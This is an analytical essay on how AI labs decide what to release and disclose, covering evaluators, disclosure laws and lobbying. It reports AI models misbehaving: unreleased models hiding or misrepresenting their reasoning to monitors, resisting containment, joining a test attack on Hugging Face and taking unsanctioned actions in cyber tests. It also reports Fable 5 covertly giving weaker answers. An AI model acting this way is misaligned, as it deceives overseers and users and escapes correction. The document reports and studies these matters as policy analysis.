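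This is useful to any lab that runs many agents at once. A safety case that treats each agent as isolated is weak if they can all write to the same place, so the lab should look for shared storage before it starts the test. The figures also show that some 500 agents used the channel without joining the attack. Researchers could study why, and whether agents would do the same in a different test.

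None of this requires a working copy of the attack. The exact steps would mainly help someone repeat it against a company with the same weaknesses, so the victim and the makers of the affected software should get them first. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that unreleased models carried out the attack. Outsiders therefore couldn't rerun the test to see whether 700 attackers out of 1,200 was typical. They had to rely on the investigators, so it was important that METR was free to publish its own findings.

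Axios also mentions 19 unsanctioned actions that AISI recorded during cyber tests. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and most of the others came from Anthropic's Mythos 5. People can learn from such a count that there is a problem, but they would need the number of test runs for each model to know which misbehaves more often.

### Claude Fable 5's hidden limits

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a 319-page system card, a developer's report on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. In one paragraph, Anthropic disclosed that the model would give deliberately weaker answers, without telling the user, when it detected requests about cutting-edge AI development, such as building infrastructure to train large models. Users did see a notice when Fable 5's limits on cybersecurity and biology applied.

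Anthropic expected the hidden limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic. That small share is only mildly reassuring, because the affected requests would come largely from the people best placed to study Anthropic's work or compete with it.

Anthropic had a security reason for hiding the limits. Users who see a notice know they have triggered a safeguard, so they can keep rewording the request until it gets through. But users can't tell a quietly weakened answer from the model's best effort. A scientist may build on bad advice. Anyone testing how well Fable 5 does AI research would get scores that were too low, and might then tell a government that automated AI research is further away than it is. The limits therefore damaged disclosure at the second level, even though Anthropic had disclosed that they existed.

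Researchers reacted angrily within hours (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said it greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype to justify monopoly. Anthropic apologised and promised to make the limits visible, but warned that its filters might block more harmless requests while it adjusted them.

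Transformer points out that the limits stayed in place. Anthropic had changed what it told users, but it still decided who could use its model to build a competing one.

Critics could object so quickly because Anthropic had described the limits in the system card. A lab that watched the episode might decide to leave out such a paragraph next time. To discourage that, critics need to judge a hidden limit less harshly when the company disclosed it than when somebody else discovered it.

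### OpenAI's pretraining figures

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published figures that labs normally treat as trade secrets. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports how well OpenAI's models predict text after pretraining, the long first stage of training on a very large body of data. Pachocki admits that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but he considers shared safety measures more urgent.

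The measure is log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss. A model reads a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. For a text of $n$ tokens,

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is the token that actually comes next. A lower $L$ means better predictions, and $e^{-L}$ is a kind of average of the probabilities the model gave to the right tokens. OpenAI measured this on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. The averages below assume natural logarithms, which are usual for this measure.

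| Log-perplexity | Average probability of the right token | What appeared, in OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50–51% | Not yet known; OpenAI expects new abilities |

Pachocki wants labs to agree on limits, based on this measure and others, that they won't cross until they can monitor AI better. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*, one possible milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. He thinks AI could find major improvements in pretraining as soon as 2027. But he did not propose a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety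 Limits*.

Perplexity has major limitations as a measure of ability, and Pachocki lists several himself. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* quotes his warning that step-by-step reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity. Labs also use different test data. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, and as models approach it, small improvements in the score may bring larger gains in ability.

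Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity scores, although they came out nearly three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress between them must have come from later stages of training, and a limit based on perplexity alone would have missed it. The scores began to improve again with GPT-5.3, from which rivals can infer that OpenAI's recent work on pretraining has succeeded. Rivals can therefore learn something about a lab's methods from its published measurements, even when the lab keeps those methods secret.

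In the race model, publishing such figures makes things worse if rivals respond by hurrying. The first response was more encouraging. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's data and published a score of 0.819. The two companies' models split text into tokens in the same way, so their scores are directly comparable. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, called this access a special case, so a score from Anthropic or Google would be stronger evidence that labs will publish in return. Mowshowitz called on both to publish, but he thinks securities law may prevent Anthropic, which has just sold shares to the public, from doing so before mid-December.

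Most outsiders can't check the scores, because the test data is OpenAI's private code. OpenAI could fix this without publishing the code by letting an independent evaluator run the test. Labs could also agree on a second text for everyone to use.

### Models that stay inside the company

The public often knows little about a lab's strongest models until long after employees have started using them. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an unreleased "Model 2", which it said was noticeably better than its other models at many internal tasks. Staff used it heavily for coding and generating data. Anthropic described the model as one of many exploratory versions it never meant to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

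The same month, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios. This was only a first-level disclosure. "Various degrees" could cover anything from minor cheating on tests to a serious attempt to escape supervision, so a reader can do little with it.

By November many employees thought some internal models were too powerful to release safely. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates at OpenAI and Anthropic. They said both companies had unreleased models that were far stronger than their public ones and hard to contain in internal tests. Some wanted to keep future models inside the labs, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Some of the most advanced models reportedly hid their reasoning or misrepresented it to the people monitoring them.

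That many sources probably didn't invent the debate, but they were anonymous and didn't say how often the behavior occurred. The rate matters because a model that hides its reasoning in one test out of a thousand is a different problem from one that does so in half of them. The article also doesn't show that the labs have stopped releasing models. Exame (2026) notes that OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra a week earlier and that neither company had announced a general halt.

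Outsiders can sometimes check a hidden model's abilities through its work. The mathematician Levent Alpöge used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. Exame reports that the communities behind Lean, a program for checking proofs, and its library Mathlib said they had verified it. People can check a proof without access to the model that helped produce it. But a correct proof doesn't show how often the model fails or how much the mathematician contributed. A lab with a strong game-playing agent could similarly publish the agent's matches, which would show how well it plays but not how easily someone could exploit it.

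An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and the attack on Hugging Face supports this. This risk is also the best reason for disclosing internal models. If an unreleased model can harm people outside the company, those people have some claim to know that it exists and what the company has learned about its dangers.

### Does withholding concentrate power in the labs?

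A lab that keeps its best model to itself can use it to build the next one. Suppose, for illustration, that the model lets staff do a month and a half of research every month, while competitors do one. After a year the lab has gained six months on them, and better models may widen the gap further. Transformer concludes that deciding who gets access to the best models is a new form of power.

Jeremy Howard, who leads the non-profit research group Fast AI, criticized the Fable 5 limits. He argued that Anthropic used its own best model to advance AI but made it harder for others to do the same, so AI would keep advancing and the imbalance of power would grow. Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, thought concentrating these abilities would slow science, including research that uses AI to study disease.

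One reply follows from Bostrom's argument and the race model, in which a developer with a long lead has time to be careful. This reply works only if the developer uses its lead for safety. Employees told Mills they feared that executives would choose profit. Mowshowitz also notes that Anthropic, in papers it filed before selling shares, said its public call to slow down AI development doesn't describe its own timetable. A lab that wants people to accept this defence of its lead could commit in advance to how it will use the time.

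Anthropic has also argued that foreign adversaries could use Claude to reduce America's advantage. This is a strong argument against publishing the parameters of the most dangerous systems. It is a weaker argument against giving access to a university or rival lab that the company could vet, and it is no reason to hide measurements from the public.

Another proposal is to let outsiders use part of what the models can do. Business Today's *Stop training new models* describes one version, in which companies would offer limited access through products for business, science and mathematics. Hospitals and mathematicians might then get much of the benefit. The labs would still choose the users and set the limits, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, so outsiders would gain much more use of the models than control over them.

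Transformer accepts that a government order forcing companies to sell to their competitors would also have drawbacks. It argues that the debate over whether Anthropic's motives are good misses the point, because a safety-minded company and a power-seeking one might withhold the same model. Outsiders can't determine the motive, but they can ask for information whose release would serve safety and reduce the lab's advantage. This includes whether a stronger internal model exists, what staff use it for and how often it breaks rules, none of which would let a criminal run the model.

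## Who decides, and what rules bind the decision

The people who decide on a release usually work for the lab that made the system. Company rules, conference checklists and a few laws limit what they can do, but most of these limits apply to large language models and hardly any to environments.

### Review inside labs

Public accounts of Pluribus and ReBeL present the decision to withhold the poker code as the research team's own. They leave out whether anyone else at Facebook had to approve it or could have overruled it. No public source identifies who password-protected Cicero's parameters or who left the training code out of the hide-and-seek release.

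Labs have published more about who can stop the release of a language model. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's safety rules (the Preparedness Framework), an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews tests of a new model and advises the company's leaders, who make the decision, though the board can reverse it. Anthropic's 2024 rules gave the final decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic has since rewritten its rules, and OpenAI began rewriting its own in August 2026.

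These procedures apply when a model might reach a danger level the company has defined. Neither company has published a comparable procedure for a simulator, a reward function or a small game-playing agent.

Researchers usually propose a release, and they gain citations and reputation from it. Lawyers and product managers are more likely to think about what competitors would gain. Neither group suffers the harm if a stranger misuses the agent, so a lab needs someone in the review whose job is to consider the people who would. That person also needs the power to delay a release, because advice is easy to ignore when a conference deadline is close.

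### When safety and trade secrets overlap

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explains that it doesn't share everything relevant to its safety work because some of the information could help malicious people and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Both reasons are legitimate, but a reader who sees only that something is missing can't tell which one applied.

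The same information often matters for both commercial and safety reasons. The amount of computing used to train a model helps a rival plan its own training run, and it helps an outsider judge how dangerous the next model might be. Both considerations also applied to the poker program Pluribus, since its team worried about cheats and Sandholm's companies held exclusive licences to much of the technology.

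A lab could make its reasons easier to judge by keeping a list of what it withheld and why, and publishing as much of the list as it safely can. Outsiders can also check who gets exceptions, because a lab that shows an item to paying customers but refuses it to critics with equally good security probably isn't withholding it over concerns about misuse.

METR already tells readers about gaps in some of its own work. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens with a statement that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where the report notes it. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its risk report, and tried to mark where nonpublic evidence had influenced their conclusions. These disclosures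 help readers see where they have to trust METR.

### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose that five labs each hold the same harmful item, such as parameters for an agent that breaks into networks. Each lab reviews the item alone and has a 20% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one lab releases it is

$$1 - (1 - 0.2)^5 = 1 - 0.8^5 \approx 0.67$$

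If each lab has a 20% chance of deciding to release an item, and the labs decide independently, the chance that at least one of five labs releases it is about 67%. With ten labs, it is 89%. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. It can happen even when no lab is reckless, because the most optimistic lab decides for all of them, and that lab is likely to be the one that has made a mistake.

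Real labs' mistakes are probably not independent. If all five rely on the same flawed test, they will tend to be wrong together, and in the extreme case the chance of a release falls back to 20%. Labs also rarely hold identical items, but they often hold close substitutes, as DeepMind and Facebook did with their Go programs. One lab's release can then defeat the purpose of the others' decisions to withhold.

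Giving every lab a veto would prevent most harmful releases but would also block useful ones. Suppose each of five labs has a 20% chance of wrongly judging a harmless, useful item dangerous. If all five must agree to release it, the chance that at least one blocks it is again 67%. The table compares four rules on the same assumptions.

| Rule for release | Chance that a harmful item gets out | Chance that a harmless item stays private |
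|---|---|---|
| Any one lab can release it | 67% | 0.03% |
| Three of five must agree | 6% | 6% |
| Four of five must agree | 0.7% | 26% |
| All five must agree | 0.03% | 67% |

A majority vote helps prevent both harmful releases and missed useful ones, because three voters have to be mistaken for the result to be wrong. A stricter rule for release makes sense if a harmful release would be much worse than a missed useful one. A lab can also release withheld parameters a year later, but it can't take them back once people have downloaded them.

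Voting has practical problems, though. Labs would have to disclose what they had built to their competitors, and competition authorities might object if rivals met to decide which products to keep off the market. An independent body could vote instead, but someone would have to choose its members and give them access to the unreleased work.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg also discuss what a lab can do without a vote. It can talk to other labs before acting, defer to a shared institution, or treat the other labs' restraint as evidence. Suppose a lab initially thinks an item is equally likely to be harmful or harmless, and every lab judges correctly 80% of the time. The lab judges the item safe, then learns that four other labs independently judged it harmful. The odds are now 64 to 1 that the item is harmful, so the lab should keep it private.

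A lab can learn from other labs' decisions not to publish an agent only if it knows their reasons. They may have kept the agent private to protect a product, or never considered publishing it. When labs don't separate their safety reasons from their commercial ones, other labs lose information that could have prevented a mistake.

If no such information is available, a lab can set itself a stricter standard. To bring the chance of a harmful release by any of the five labs back down to 20%, each would have to reduce its own chance of error to about 4.4%. A stricter standard will make labs withhold more harmless work unless they also get better at telling it from harmful work. A critic could also object that the remedy works only if every lab adopts it, because a careless lab would go on as before while the careful ones published less.

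### What the NeurIPS checklist covers

University researchers may have no safety committee, but a conference can question them about risks. Authors who submit to NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference, fill in a checklist of 16 questions. One is whether the paper describes safeguards for releasing "data or models that have a high risk for misuse". The question lists pre-trained language models, image generators and scraped datasets as examples, but doesn't mention environments. Authors whose work poses no such risk can answer "N/A".

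Two recent environment papers answered "N/A", though two examples can't show how most authors respond. Berseth explains that the release of Agentick, the set of 37 grid-world tasks, consists of synthetic environments, recordings of reference policies and benchmark code, with no high-risk assets. *DynamAuction* (Patard, Pla and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulator in which a single buyer bids for a series of items, such as advertising slots, and each win changes what the next is worth. The researchers say they answered "N/A" because they released no pre-trained language model or data.

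Both answers seem reasonable for these projects, because nobody can do much damage with an agent that solves grid puzzles, and better bidding on advertisements is a minor concern. But the DynamAuction answer depends on the type of file released, so the makers of a realistic network-attack simulator could give the same answer. Agentick's results show that the type of file does not reliably indicate what people can do with it. Its recordings almost doubled a small language model's score, so a release without a trained agent can still supply much of what someone needs to make one.

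The checklist's question on broader impacts applies to any technology, so it could reveal a dangerous training environment. Under the guidelines, authors should point out any direct path to harmful uses, and gated release is a possible remedy. Berseth's answer cites the risk of speeding up autonomous systems without adequate oversight. Patard and colleagues answered that they discuss both good and bad effects, but their justification mentions only a benefit.

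NeurIPS also gives environment developers a reason to publish their code. Reviewers can't reject a paper simply for lacking code unless the code is central to the contribution, and the checklist's example of such a contribution is a new open-source benchmark. Language model developers can meet the reproducibility requirement by providing access to a hosted copy. Developers of a risky environment may therefore find it harder to withhold their code than developers of a risky model.

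NeurIPS could fix part of this by adding environments and reward functions to the safeguards question, and by asking what an agent trained in them could do elsewhere. Authors who post their work online before review would still get the question too late, so Righetti and Boulanin want preprint servers to screen high-risk robotics papers too.

### The dispute over evaluators' right to publish

An outside evaluator can check a lab's secret work, but can tell the public what it found only if the lab allows it. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI agreed that evaluators should have "editorial independence", and Sam Altman promised them "employee-like access". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles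 for assessors also include time to fix problems before publication, as is usual in computer security.

On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that in negotiations both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said the companies still wanted strict editorial control on 5 October. By 8 October, one person said, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on from the issue.

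The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. Measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. The second could leave labs short of evaluators, because few groups do this work.

Anthropic replied that the account didn't describe all of its discussions accurately. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said it normally redacted confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

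Neither reply fully contradicts the story. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over newcomers. OpenAI's right to redact could have much the same effect as a right of approval if the company alone decides what is confidential. Reuters also saw an existing contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the lab's consent.

OpenAI redacted nonpublic information from the report by METR and Redwood Research on the Hugging Face attack. The investigators also revised the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after hearing from the company, though they said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. OpenAI first offered them two days on site, which became six days over three visits. They got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps.

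The investigators stood by their findings and praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. But they said they had worried about discouraging companies from inviting evaluators after serious incidents, and that this had influenced their drafting, editing and redactions. An evaluator that depends on future invitations has a reason to soften its report, even if its contract lets it publish everything. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access has a downside.

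More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a letter setting out evaluators' minimum conditions: independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators start from a developer's specific safety claims and try to confirm or refute them in public reports. This would make it harder for a lab to steer evaluators towards questions with favourable answers, if the lab has made claims worth testing.

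### The agreements that followed

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early discussions with Hugging Face.

The same month, OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the company had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the employees shared, but Balesni said his former colleagues had become afraid to speak. If so, evaluators may now hear less from staff, regardless of what their contracts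 allow.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November, announced in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
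| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Can't publish results on internal-only models |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and monitoring | Alignment work covers only that run in the first phase |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings |

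Apollo Research has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but can't object to a finding just because it is unfavourable. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits it worked under. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can report the refusal and how that limits its conclusions.

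*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot in which Transluce staff will have six weeks of access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' raw written reasoning. Transluce has editorial control and takes no payment, but its agreement forbids it to publish results on internal-only models, which the public knows least about.

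The complete findings go to the board's Safety and Security Committee, and Transluce can raise disagreements with it directly. The committee could act on a serious finding that nobody outside had heard about, but if it did nothing, the public wouldn't know the finding existed. A lab could reduce this problem by letting evaluators publish a short statement on each internal model after a fixed delay, without technical details.

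Critics say the agreements fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, complained that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

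Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the assessors' staff and can set different terms for each organisation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to more employees. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but Transluce's published terms confirm that OpenAI must approve Transluce's embedded staff.

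Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors, but thinks the programme doesn't meet Altman's commitment. That seems fair, though the agreements do let evaluators tell readers what the lab kept from them, a right evaluators often lacked.

### Disclosure laws

The EU, California and New York have passed laws that require developers to disclose information about large AI models, but none requires a lab to publish its parameters, code or environments.

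Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, to keep technical documentation for regulators, inform companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Providers are exempt from the first two duties if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its parameters, its architecture and information on its use. They must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the summary.

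The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk". Under the Act, any general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ computing operations is presumed to be in this category. Providers of these models also have to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in 2025, a licence restricted to research or non-commercial use doesn't count as open source. A lab that released a general-purpose model under the licence used for Cicero's parameters would therefore not qualify for the exemption.

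California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and applies to "frontier" models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. Developers must publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. Developers have 15 days to report critical safety incidents to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

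SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets and information that could endanger security. A company that does so must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of information it removed and why, and must keep the full text for five years. OpenAI and Anthropic could make the same commitment to their evaluators. Readers of the evaluators' reports would then know more than whether "major" redactions exist.

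The law also protects certain safety staff from retaliation if they report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or people inside the company with the power to deal with it. Private evaluators aren't on that list, so an employee who takes a concern to METR instead of the attorney general may have less protection, even if METR is better placed to understand the concern.

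New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to SB 53. Like SB 53, it applies to frontier models and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. Under the RAISE Act, they must report a safety incident within 72 hours.

Game-playing agents are far below these thresholds. The KataGo network that Wang and colleagues attacked took about 15,000 days to train, measured on a single Nvidia V100 chip. Even at the chip's top rated speed of 125 trillion operations a second, that is about $1.6 \times 10^{23}$ operations, or about 1/600 of California's threshold. KataGo also isn't a general-purpose model. A small agent that sets prices or attacks networks could do more harm than KataGo with less computing, and these duties would still not apply to it.

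### Export rules and published work

The US Export Administration Regulations are broader and cover many kinds of software and technical information. They restrict sending some of it abroad or sharing it with certain foreign nationals inside the United States. Published work, such as work posted online for anyone to download and pass on, is generally exempt, with an exception for some encryption software.

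In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued export controls on the parameters of the most heavily trained closed models but exempted published parameters. In May 2025 it announced that it would rescind the controls.

Because of this exemption, a lab that chooses vetted access out of concern about misuse may have more legal work to do than one that releases everything publicly. A lab that posts a realistic network-attack environment for everyone is usually outside the rules. If it instead sends the same files to five approved researchers abroad, on condition that they don't share them, it hasn't published them, and the rules can apply. Ordinary game software needs no licence for most countries, but the United States controls some tools for breaking into computers.

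| Rule | Does it reach an environment released without a model? |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties on general-purpose models | No, because the duties attach to models |
| SB 53 | No, because it covers frontier models and their developers |
| RAISE Act | No, for the same reason |
| US export rules | Yes in principle, but publication usually exempts it |

The laws on models can still affect environments indirectly. A developer that used an environment to train a very large model might have to describe the training method to EU regulators. But under these laws, a lab can decide for itself whether to publish an environment without a model.

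### Government influence on releases

US officials have influenced releases without any law of this kind. Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #167* (May 2026) that the White House wanted to see new models before release and be able to veto them, and that it had used this veto to stop Anthropic from giving more organisations access to Mythos. He doubted that this was legal. Anthropic had widened access by June, so any block was temporary or partial.

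OpenAI faced similar pressure over GPT-5.6. According to The Information, Altman told employees that the company would first release the model to a small group of partners because the federal government had asked it to. He wrote in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview, and that he hoped for a wider release a couple of weeks later.

There are good arguments for involving the government. Officials may know about threats that a lab doesn't, and they don't earn money from the model. A single reviewer could also stop the most optimistic lab from deciding for everyone. But officials can favour friendly companies or punish critics, and a private request leaves no written decision for a court or the public to examine.

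The White House hasn't published a framework for these evaluations, so companies can't know in advance what they have to show. The heads of leading AI companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September. It lists independent evaluation as one of four measures but contains no instructions for carrying it out, Reuters reports. OpenAI presents its November agreements as part of its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

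The administration's approach has also been inconsistent. It asked OpenAI to stagger a release, then relied largely on voluntary promises, and Trump praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing", according to CNBC. A lab planning a release can't tell from this whether officials will want to approve its customers or leave it alone.

### Lobbying on open models

Companies also try to shape the rules that will apply to their competitors. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that both companies have warned policymakers about the risks of powerful open-weight models. Amodei argues that open models are harder to keep safe because a developer loses control of the parameters once it releases them. Critics, including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, say closer scrutiny could become regulatory capture, in which large companies end up with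 rules that keep smaller ones out.

The companies have a commercial interest because open models compete with the products they sell. Amodei's point may still be right, and AISI, which sells no models, gives the same warning. OpenAI has published open models, and a spokesperson told Axios that advances in Chinese open models "are not an argument against openness". OpenAI wants a national framework for evaluating new models quickly, but hasn't explained how open models would fit into it.

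Part of the argument is about distillation, or training one model on the output of another. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said his agency views Chinese distillation as a form of intellectual property theft. Supporters of open models fear that a policy based on this view would also restrict independently developed models. Depending on how officials define distillation, it could also affect multi-agent research, because training an imitator on records of another agent's play is a similar technique. A lab that wants others to train on its records should explicitly permit it.

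Restrictions aimed at China could also hurt American researchers. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on technology, told Axios that losing access to all Chinese models would be a big problem for research, because people can study and modify open models more freely than closed ones. The models researchers could lose include Kimi K2.5, which was trained to direct a team of agents.

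OpenAI and Anthropic agree less about rules for themselves. In Massachusetts, Anthropic supported a version of a safety bill that required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, with public reports on the findings, and let the state attorney general sue companies that didn't comply. OpenAI later endorsed a version without these requirements. The version Anthropic supported would have made publishing test results a legal requirement, whereas under the November agreements OpenAI can still decide which models an evaluator may write about.
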